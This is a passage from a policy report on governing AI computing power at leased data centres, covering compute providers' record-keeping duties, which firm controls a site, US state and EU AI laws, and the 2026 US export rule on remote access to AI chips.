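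Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer computing power towards uses they favour, or to enforce rules. For example, they might require cloud companies to report large training runs, or require several parties to consent to a risky run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

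The paper also acknowledges that compute governance has limits. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, some dangerous specialised models need little computing power, and strict controls give people a reason to evade them. The approach therefore suits the largest projects best, and the paper recommends leaving small users alone.

Leasing makes little difference to how visible a data centre is or how many firms make chips. It matters more for withholding and counting computing power, because someone must have the right to withhold it and someone must hold the records.

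### Compute providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would give both jobs to compute providers, the firms that supply computing power for developing or running AI. Governments already use private companies in this way. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse to carry some people.

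A compute provider would protect models and data from theft, record how much computing each customer used, check who its customers were and whether they had described their work truthfully, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

Providers already collect much of the necessary information because they use it for billing and maintenance. The table follows Heim and colleagues on what each kind of record could show, and adds which firm would probably hold that record when a neocloud leases a building.

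| Information | Likely holder | What it could show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Neocloud | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Neocloud | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Neocloud; the landlord may also meter the hall's power | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
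| Activity of the chips and memory in each server | Neocloud, if it manages the servers | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, data and training settings | Customer | Details of the model and its training | Providers do not normally see these |

The number of chips and hours gives an upper limit on the computation a customer could have done. At 40% utilisation, the Rubin GPUs that would fit in the first phase of Hut 8's Beacon Point campus could perform about 5.8 × 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers in 30 days. From one month's bill, a regulator could learn that the customer could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but not that it had done so, because the customer could have used the chips to answer users' questions.

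Distinguishing training from inference takes more detailed measurements. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software was 95% accurate at distinguishing between AI jobs that used ten different model designs. This would be harder in real data centres, where equipment and software vary more and some customers might try to hide what they were doing.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that the law covers, and its software is wrong 5% of the time. The software would catch nine or ten of those runs but also flag about 50 other jobs. The paper suggests asking customers to declare what they are running, so the provider can compare the declarations with its measurements and investigate doubtful cases.

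The definition of a provider is a problem at leased sites. Heim and colleagues focus on the legal "entities that own and operate data centers" rather than individual buildings. This works for a company like Google, which has many buildings but one set of customer accounts. They also count firms that use their own computers as providers, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by calling its use internal.

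At Abilene, the firms that own the buildings do not run the cloud inside them. Some sites belong to special-purpose companies, such as Laidley in Louisiana. A duty to check customers would achieve little if it fell on a company that exists mainly to own a building.

### Four powers over a site

Control over a data centre consists of four powers: to switch off the site, to remove the chips, to see what runs and to decide what runs. Which firm holds each power depends on which firm has each of the six layers.

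| Power | Self-built | Powered shell | Neocloud | AI developer renting through a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the site | Hyperscaler | Landlord | Landlord | Site developer |
| Remove the chips | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Neocloud | Cloud company |
| See what runs | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Customer in full, neocloud in part | AI developer in full, cloud company in part |
| Decide what runs | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Customer, but the neocloud can refuse | AI developer, but the cloud company can refuse |

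Any of several firms can usually switch off a site. The landlord can open a breaker, and the utility can disconnect the whole campus. If a site has no grid connection, like the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, a government that wanted to shut it down would have to go through the site's operator or its gas supplier.

A landlord may be able to switch off a tenant's power, but doing so because it disliked the tenant's work would probably breach the lease, unless the lease or a court order allowed it. Switching off the power would also cut off every other customer in the hall, and a developer that had saved a checkpoint could still resume its training run elsewhere.

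Removing the chips has a more lasting effect. The firm that owns the chips has the power to remove them, and that power may pass to its lenders if it defaults.

The firm that manages the servers can measure their activity, but normally only the user sees the code and data. Some customers rent "bare-metal" servers, on which they install all the software themselves. The provider then sees less of what happens inside each server, though it still controls the network.

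The customer decides what to run, but the provider can close the customer's account. Providers already do this when customers break the terms of service. Blocking one model while leaving the account open is much harder, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data.

At Abilene, Crusoe can cut the electricity to the buildings OpenAI uses. Oracle can remove the chips or end OpenAI's access, and only OpenAI knows in detail what it is training. In the neighbouring buildings that Microsoft is leasing, Microsoft will probably have all of these powers itself, though it will share control of the electricity supply with Crusoe.

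For leased sites, a compute provider is therefore better defined as any firm that can grant or withdraw access to the chips, including access for its own staff.

### Landlords, resellers and guarantors

A triple-net landlord that never enters the halls may own the data centre, but it is not a compute provider under this definition. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed customer checks that would probably not have applied to such a landlord either. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers products that provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", whereas a landlord provides space, power and cooling.

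The landlord may still have useful evidence, because it often meters each hall's power. Heim and colleagues cite studies in which software identified types of computing job fairly accurately from power use alone. But those studies covered individual jobs, and a neocloud's hall may run many at once. A landlord might notice that a hall had run at full power for two months but not know which customer was responsible. It would be reasonable to expect a landlord to know its tenant, keep its power records and obey a lawful order to disconnect, but not to police the tenant's customers.

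Resale can separate information about the servers from information about who is using them. Suppose a neocloud rents servers to a hyperscaler, which uses them to serve an AI developer. If the neocloud checks its customer's identity, it will correctly record the hyperscaler's name but learn nothing about the developer. The neocloud has the measurements from the servers, while the hyperscaler has the developer's name and account. Both companies are providers because both can cut off access.

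BIS proposed to treat American resellers as providers, and to make American providers require their foreign resellers to check customers' identities. Some firm in the chain would then have to verify a foreign developer's identity. The firms would still need a way to link that identity to the server measurements, such as a common reference number for each rented cluster. Without such a link, two firms might report the same training run, or each might assume that the other had reported it.

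A guarantor's position can change suddenly. Google has backstopped some of Fluidstack's leases. Suppose a backstop also allowed the guarantor to take over the lease if the neocloud failed. Before the takeover, the guarantor would hold none of the four powers and could not sensibly check the neocloud's customers. Afterwards it would control the hall, but the chips would still belong to the neocloud or its lenders.

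During such a handover, it might be unclear who could close an account or who held the customer records. A failing company may not look after its records well. A rule could require the records to pass to whichever firm takes over the servers, and require that firm to check the existing customers again.

BIS's proposed test for hidden owners would probably not identify the guarantor in advance. The test covers individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or hold at least 25% of it, and a company can act as guarantor without doing either.

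### A developer with several providers

Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing agreement with the neocloud Nscale in August 2026. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* later reported discussions about another agreement of the same size. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes a lease of capacity from Akamai, a cloud company. Each provider would see only the part of Anthropic's work that ran on its own computers.

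Computing power is scarce, so a developer has good reason to use several providers. But a developer could also split a training run among providers to avoid attention, so that none of them sees enough computing to report it. Criminals do something similar when they split a large bank payment into small ones, which is called structuring.

Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to avoid the reporting threshold for the most advanced models by dividing their training among providers. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above the level of existing models, a developer would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few providers have enough capacity.

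That argument has weakened since 2024, because a single large building can now do much more computation. The first phase of Beacon Point could perform 10^26 operations in about five days. A developer could train at one site for four days, save a checkpoint and continue at another. This is impractical with landlords, who want tenants for 10 years or more, but neoclouds also rent out chips for short periods. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it computes in total. A customer that rented all of Beacon Point would then stand out even if it left after four days.

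Anthropic wants the Akamai capacity for work on central processing units (CPUs), the ordinary processors found in most computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding non-AI computing from regulation, but a rule that did so by counting only AI chips would leave out this $11.6 billion contract. The omission would make little difference to an estimate of the computing power used for training, because AI chips do most of that work. It could matter more for AI agents, which may run ordinary software on CPUs as they carry out a task.

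### Does leasing weaken oversight?

Leasing may weaken oversight because each firm needs to know little about how the computing power is used. A landlord can collect rent without knowing who the neocloud's customers are, and the neocloud can bill those customers without knowing what they are training. If an AI developer gets its computing power through a landlord, a neocloud and a hyperscaler, all three may be unable to describe the developer's work. A regulator would have to deal with more companies and more confidential contracts to learn what one firm would know at a self-built site.

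If Google trained a model on its own chips in its own building, only its employees could check its figures. Heim and colleagues regard in-house computing as especially difficult to oversee for this reason, and suggest inspections and whistleblower schemes. At Abilene, by contrast, Oracle should know how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, and Crusoe should know how much power the buildings drew. OpenAI could not greatly understate its computing use without Oracle's cooperation.

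Leasing therefore adds firms that could check a developer's claims, but it is less likely to add firms that would refuse to serve the developer. Keeping records costs a provider little, whereas losing a major customer could ruin it. Oracle needs customers like OpenAI to cover its own rent, and in Ohio Nvidia is OpenAI's guarantor as well as its chip supplier.

Heim and colleagues warn that such close ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, perhaps as a condition of a licence. Without such rules, a regulator should rely more on a provider's routine billing records than on its willingness to cut off its largest customer.

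### Privacy and trade secrets

A firm that holds a record might not be free to use or share it. A landlord can normally read its own power meters, but the lease determines when it may enter the tenant's halls. A neocloud can measure its servers as far as its terms of service allow. Providers generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data without permission, unless they must to keep the system working or comply with the law. A guarantor sees only the information its contract entitles it to, which is probably mostly financial.

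Privacy law protects individuals more strictly than companies. Heim and colleagues argue that this makes their plan easier to justify, because the customers who train the most advanced models are a few large firms. The 2024 American proposal, by contrast, covered every foreign customer of an American cloud company, however small. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about making providers collect and disclose information about their users.

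Trade secrets are a greater concern for AI developers. Records of chip use could reveal when a developer is training a new model and roughly how large it is. The provider may also be a competitor, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out computing power and make their own AI models. If providers shared records to detect training runs split between them, more competitors could learn about a developer's plans, and the sharing might break competition law.

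Each provider can limit the exposure by keeping its own records and releasing them only when a regulator asks or when it suspects a violation. Confidential computing can also help by sealing off part of the chip from the provider. The customer can use it to prove a particular fact, such as whether it used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 and several newer chips support this, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested the method for checking large training runs. Until regulators can rely on such proofs, confidential computing will mainly reduce what providers can see.

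### Duties on developers and duties on providers

Lawmakers have mostly placed duties on AI developers. The table compares four such laws with two proposals for duties on compute providers.

| Measure | Who has the duty | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
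| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents; secure the model and its physical infrastructure | These duties began in August 2025 |
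| California's SB 1047 | Operators of large computing clusters, as well as developers | Identify customers able to train the largest models; be able to shut down their computing | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| BIS's 2024 proposal | American cloud companies and resellers | Verify foreign customers; report some large training runs | No final rule found |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois audits as the first of their kind required by a state.

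Laws that regulate developers handle multiple suppliers well. A developer must count all the computing that went into a model, no matter who owned the chips, so splitting a training run among ten neoclouds would not take it below the threshold. But the developer supplies the total. These laws would not require a neocloud to tell anyone if its records contradicted that total, and they would not cover a neocloud that only rented out chips.

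The Illinois audits could help, but auditors may also need records from the developer's cloud companies. A developer could secure access to these by including audit rights in its contracts. If it rents through a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud, both contracts would need to include these rights.

The EU's security duty has a similar weakness. A developer has to protect the infrastructure its model runs on, but it may have no contract with the landlord whose guards control the entrance. In that case, it has to rely on the cloud company to get the landlord's promises to protect the site.

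Rules for cloud providers can reach a developer that has not reported its own work, but BIS's proposal applied mainly to foreign customers. Cloud companies would have collected basic details from every customer but would not have had to verify the identities of purely American ones, so the proposal would have done little to check companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues want to extend identity checks to American customers, but only to those using enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

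The BIS proposal met strong opposition. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of stopping foreign cyberattacks but argued the measures would be ineffective. Other critics said determined attackers would evade identity checks. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, companies also warned that honest AI developers might move to foreign cloud providers. Some wanted BIS to drop the disclosure requirements, while others asked it to cover fewer products and companies.

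The proposal appears to have stalled. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists no later step. The proposal was based on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the one on AI training but left in place the 2021 order on verifying foreign customers. BIS has since turned to export licences for data centres that give Chinese companies significant remote computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

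California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. It would have applied to operators of clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second and very fast internal networks. Rubin GPUs would need about 63 MW of IT load to reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, or 14 MW with 8-bit numbers. A similar law today would therefore apply to many leased AI sites, including some that are small by current standards. SB 53, which California passed a year later, left out the duties on cluster operators.

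Developer and provider duties would work better together. Suppose a developer reports that it used three neoclouds to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold. The regulator could ask the neoclouds how many chips the developer had rented and for how long. If those chips could have performed at most 9 × 10^25 operations, the claim would be consistent with the records. If they could have performed 6 × 10^26, the regulator would have reason to ask what else the developer had run on them. This check would fail if the developer concealed its use of a fourth neocloud, unless that neocloud also had to identify and report its largest customers.

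## Export rules on computing power rented across borders

In November 2026 the United States began using export rules to control whom data centres abroad may serve, though it has not made cloud companies report their largest customers. The export rules had previously dealt with where a chip went and who received it, so a company that could not buy a chip could often rent access to one in another country.

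### How renting avoided the licence

Suppose that in early 2025 a Chinese company wanted to use 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A seller needed an American licence to ship them to the company in Shenzhen or to its subsidiary in Malaysia. But a Malaysian cloud company could buy the chips without a licence and rent the same computing power to the Chinese company.

The gap came from how BIS, which runs the export rules, interpreted them. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Customers could therefore use chips remotely without a licence, even from countries to which exporting the chips required one.

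Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, built a large business renting out computing power across borders. It supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in South-East Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts related chip sales, which it describes as sales to China, at over $7 billion. The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how much computing power Megaspeed's Chinese customers rented.

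American officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China itself, which the export rules already prohibited. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police checked the company's sites. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's government has looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

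If Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, the government needed to enforce its existing rules. Those rules did not cover renting the chips out, so restricting that would have required a new rule.

### The rules before November 2026

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to close loopholes, with effect from November 17, 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Sellers now needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were going elsewhere. This stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips freely through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, but did not stop them from renting computing power.

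In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This "AI Diffusion Rule" would have divided the world into tiers with different licensing terms and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Industry and American allies protested. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and would write a replacement "in the future", as *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. The replacement took 18 months.

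In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China. From January 2026, sellers could ask for case-by-case review of US exports of chips below a set speed and memory bandwidth. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to the law firm Pillsbury, sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, a laboratory in the United States had to test samples, and the buyer had to check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

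The same rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. For most of 2026, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than at its own site in Malaysia. It needed no licence to rent H200s from a Malaysian company.

Congress was separately working to close the gap. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but it had not become law when BIS acted. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Act would still matter despite the BIS rule, because a later administration could withdraw the rule without asking Congress.

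### Two licence requirements

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its replacement on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so it applied before the public had commented. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) uses the term "super intelligence" where most documents would use "AI", because of an executive order on terminology.

Under the broader requirement, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China (which under the rule includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Indirect access counts,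 so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller.

"Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller that deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' owners.

The requirement covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule still applies when an American chip is built into a foreign server, however small the American share of the server's value. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

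The other requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely than normal to be diverted to forbidden users. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to these countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

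### What "significant" computing power means

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip:

- TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 15,800. Around 760 of them together reach the threshold. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, they would cost about $30 million. Megaspeed's reported $12 billion of deals would be about 400 times that amount.

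Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. Nvidia's Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 140,000, so 86 of them would be enough. That is little more than one rack, and less than 0.1% of the Rubins that would fit in the first phase of Hut 8's Beacon Point campus.

This threshold is far below what a company needs to train a leading model. At 40% utilisation, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. BIS's stated aim of making it harder for companies from embargoed countries to train advanced models would have justified a higher threshold. But the rule is also meant to cover running finished models, which takes fewer chips, and a low threshold makes it harder to spread a training run over many small sites.

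The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and work as one. A company that rented just under the limit at each of 20 sites could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. But to train one model, the sites would have to exchange data constantly, which would probably make them linked.

It is less clear whether a provider has to add together the computing power it rents to different customers. BIS's introduction to the rule describes computing power supplied to "an entity", but its summary refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H200s, none would come near the threshold, but their combined TPP would be 15.8 million. A cautious provider would use the combined figure until BIS says otherwise.

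The length of a rental does not seem to matter, because TPP measures speed. A company that rented 1,000 H200s would exceed 12 million TPP whether it rented them for a weekend or a year.

### What applies from when

News reports differ on when the rule took effect, though the text of the rule resolves most of the disagreement. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press story dated November 16, reported that it took effect immediately. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a 90-day delay for the whole rule, while Johnson applies the delay to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

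| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
| About December 19, 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for some shipments that were already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Deadline for data centres that were already over the threshold to get a licence |

The 90 days therefore help only data centres that were supplying significant computing power to covered companies before publication. A Malaysian company that ordered new chips on November 20 needed a licence straight away.

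Existing sites that miss the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS does not say that they will have broken the law, perhaps because export rules cover the movement of goods and changes in who uses them or for what purpose. If a data centre starts serving a large Chinese customer in December, BIS can treat the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. A data centre already serving that customer in October made the change before the rule existed. Providers could also challenge BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

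BIS's most practical threat is to cut off the supply of new chips. This would hurt a neocloud that expects to replace its equipment every few years, but would matter less to a company that planned to run its current chips until they wore out.

### A Malaysian landlord with a Chinese-owned tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a powered shell in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and leases it to a cloud company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. The tenant supplies the chips.

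Under rules in force since 2023, the tenant's suppliers need a licence because of its parent company, even if all its customers are Malaysian. The new Malaysian requirement also applies. The tenant will struggle to fill the building with American chips unless BIS grants licences more readily than its January policy suggests.

It is less clear whether the landlord needs a licence. When a site starts serving covered companies after its chips have arrived, the rule requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to obtain one. The landlord owns the data centre in the everyday sense, but the words "party making the transfer" suggest that BIS means whoever controls the chips and changes their use, which here is the tenant. That reading makes more sense because the landlord cannot decide who gets access to the servers.

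Even so, a separate American export rule, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to store, finance or service controlled goods if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A landlord that knew its tenant's chips had arrived illegally could be at risk for housing and powering them, and so could a bank that lent against them. The landlord should therefore find out who ultimately owns its tenant and ask for evidence that the chips arrived lawfully, though it has little reason to know what each of the tenant's customers is computing.

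A long lease makes the problem worse, because the tenant may owe rent for ten years on a hall it cannot fill. If the tenant fails, the landlord has to find another that can get chips. The landlord could protect itself by asking for a guarantee from the tenant's Chinese parent company, or by requiring proof of a licence before it starts building.

### A Singapore neocloud with a few Chinese customers

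Suppose a Singapore neocloud with no Chinese owners runs 20,000 H200s, and Chinese companies rent 2% of them. That is 400 chips, with a combined TPP of about 6.3 million, so the neocloud is below the threshold. If they rented 5%, or 1,000 chips, the combined TPP would be about 15.8 million and the neocloud would need a licence.

The rule limits combined TPP, not the share of the business. If the neocloud replaced its H200s with Rubins and kept renting 400 chips to the same Chinese customers, the chips' combined TPP would rise to 56 million, which is over the limit. It could also exceed the limit by renting them another 400 H200s at a linked site in Johor. Whoever approves such changes needs to know the limit, or the neocloud could break the rule by upgrading its servers.

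The neocloud has to know where its customers are headquartered, who their ultimate parents are, and whether any of them are resellers. This is harder when a customer has moved its head office from Shanghai to Singapore but left most of its staff and shareholders in China. BIS requires due diligence on direct and indirect ownership, but the licence depends on headquarters, which can be in a different country from the owners.

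It is also unclear how the rule applies to services that run on shared chips. A Chinese company might send questions to a model that the neocloud runs for hundreds of customers, without controlling any chips itself. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, which could include this service. Counting the chips is easy when a customer rents whole servers, but it would be difficult to say how many shared chips to count for one customer among hundreds.

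The neocloud is in Singapore and is not American, so its next order of chips will need a licence even if it loses all its Chinese customers.

### An American hyperscaler in Johor

If Microsoft or Amazon rented a building in Johor and filled it with its own chips, the exporter could ship the chips without a Malaysian licence as long as it filed the required reports. The landlord's nationality should not matter, because the chips are for an American company.

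The exclusion does not cover the requirement on Chinese use, so the hyperscaler would need a licence if the Johor site gave Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. A hyperscaler's data centres tend to share networks and workloads, so BIS might count customers in Johor together with those in Singapore or Tokyo. A company with a very large cloud business could then pass the threshold even if no single site did.

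The exemption for recommendation systems could help, since Chinese online shops and social media companies rent computing power abroad. But the cloud company would have to rely on the customer's declaration, and the customer could use the same GPUs to train a language model at night.

Leasing adds a complication if the hyperscaler rents finished servers from a Malaysian neocloud. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The neocloud is the buyer and the hyperscaler is arguably the end user, but the hyperscaler's customers also use the chips. If the exclusion applied, a neocloud could import chips without a licence by first signing an American tenant. BIS would presumably want to know what happened to the chips when that tenant left.

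All three cases involve data centres outside the United States. A chip that a cloud company buys and installs in Virginia is not exported, so the rule does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting it. BIS's stalled 2024 proposal on customer checks would have covered that rental.

### Why close the gap

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If selling 1,000 chips to a Chinese company threatens American security, renting it the same 1,000 chips should pose a similar threat, because the buyer wants the computing power rather than the hardware. BIS is concerned that advanced models could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation, none of which depends on where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes the same case more bluntly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

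Chinese companies were already using the gap through Megaspeed, which supplied them with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. The reported figures cover chip sales, not rented computing power, so it is hard to tell how much Chinese developers would lose if BIS refused the licences.

The consistency argument is weaker than it looks, because access to a rented chip is easier to withdraw. An American or Singaporean company that owns the chips can close the customer's account if relations worsen or it finds misuse. Cutting off access to chips in Shenzhen is harder. One could therefore argue for letting Chinese companies rent chips under supervision while refusing to sell to them. American policy now allows applications for both, and for chips like the H200 it is not obviously stricter about sales than rentals.

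This argument depends on supervision, which the old rules did not require of an overseas provider. BIS could require it by attaching conditions on record-keeping and allowed uses to case-by-case licences.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

The rule relies heavily on companies to investigate their own customers. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries and does not explain how it will measure success. It also raises the question of whether better enforcement of the old rules would have done more than new licences.

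The Megaspeed case supports that concern. Officials began investigating in 2024 and the case was still open in November 2026, even though it involved physical chips and a seller with records of each sale. Remote customers are harder to track because a provider can add or remove one in minutes without moving any equipment.

Politics may affect enforcement as much as staffing does. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a dispute with China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. BIS must now enforce it, and case-by-case review leaves room to be strict or lenient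 as relations with China change.

The rule has one strong means of enforcement, because almost every large provider will want more American chips and so has a reason to comply even where American investigators cannot visit. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Lost sales and Chinese chips

American companies could lose revenue if Chinese customers rent less computing power. The reported deals with Megaspeed suggest billions of dollars are at risk, but companies may keep much of that revenue while chips are scarce. Rental prices are rising, so a neocloud that turns away a Chinese customer can probably rent to someone else. The loss would be larger if demand for AI computing fell and providers had idle servers.

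A longer-term objection is that the rule will push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. That would give Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue, and the United States would lose influence over computing it no longer supplied. But the rule could also slow that shift by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories in other countries. Providers outside China have another reason to hesitate to use certain Huawei AI chips, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

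The rule's long-term effect depends mostly on Chinese chip manufacturing, which the United States also tries to limit by restricting sales of chipmaking machinery. None of this evidence shows what Chinese chipmakers will be able to do in five years. The rule could hold back Chinese AI for much longer than that, but if Chinese chipmakers catch up, it will only have delayed China's progress, and American companies will have lost a market because of it.

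### The burden on host countries

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to weaken demand for AI computing at both existing and new data centres in South-East Asia, with Malaysia affected most. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (Park, 2026) quotes his comments from Bloomberg. A landlord in Johor who built for Chinese tenants may struggle to find others that need as much space.

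The five-country requirement also favours American companies over local ones. An American hyperscaler can put 1,000 new chips in Johor if its supplier files reports, while a Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers has to wait for a licence. Tenants want capacity quickly, so even a short delay could send them to the hyperscaler. BIS may think the lower smuggling risk justifies this, but the requirement depends on a company's nationality, not its record.

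Host governments are still deciding how to respond. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A few days before the rule's release, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law would raise providers' costs, but it could help Malaysia protect its supply of chips and show that it does not tolerate evasion.

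## What outsiders can learn about a leased site

A government can order cloud companies under its jurisdiction to hand over their records. Residents, researchers and foreign governments usually can't, so they rely on public documents and what they can see from outside a site. They may want to know whether a data centre exists, how large it is, who uses it, and what those users are computing.

| What an outsider wants to know | Where to look | What is often missing at a leased site |
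|---|---|---|
| Whether the site exists | Building and air-quality permits, satellite images | Little, once construction starts |
| How large it is | Utility filings, generator permits, images of cooling equipment, the landlord's announcements | The type of chips |
| Who uses it | Company accounts, tax agreements, press reports | The tenant's name, and the names of a neocloud's customers |
| What runs there | The developer's own statements; energy reports give weak clues | Almost everything |

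Companies and officials produce most of these records for other purposes, which explains many of the gaps. A utility filing may show a site's power demand years before the site opens but name only a project company, as with Laidley in Louisiana. A hyperscaler's accounts give the total rent it has committed to pay, usually without listing the buildings.

### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI uses mostly public evidence. Its *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of back-up generators and a substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already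 knew in Indiana.

That comparison works because Amazon repeats its own designs. In a leased building, a familiar design may identify only the landlord.

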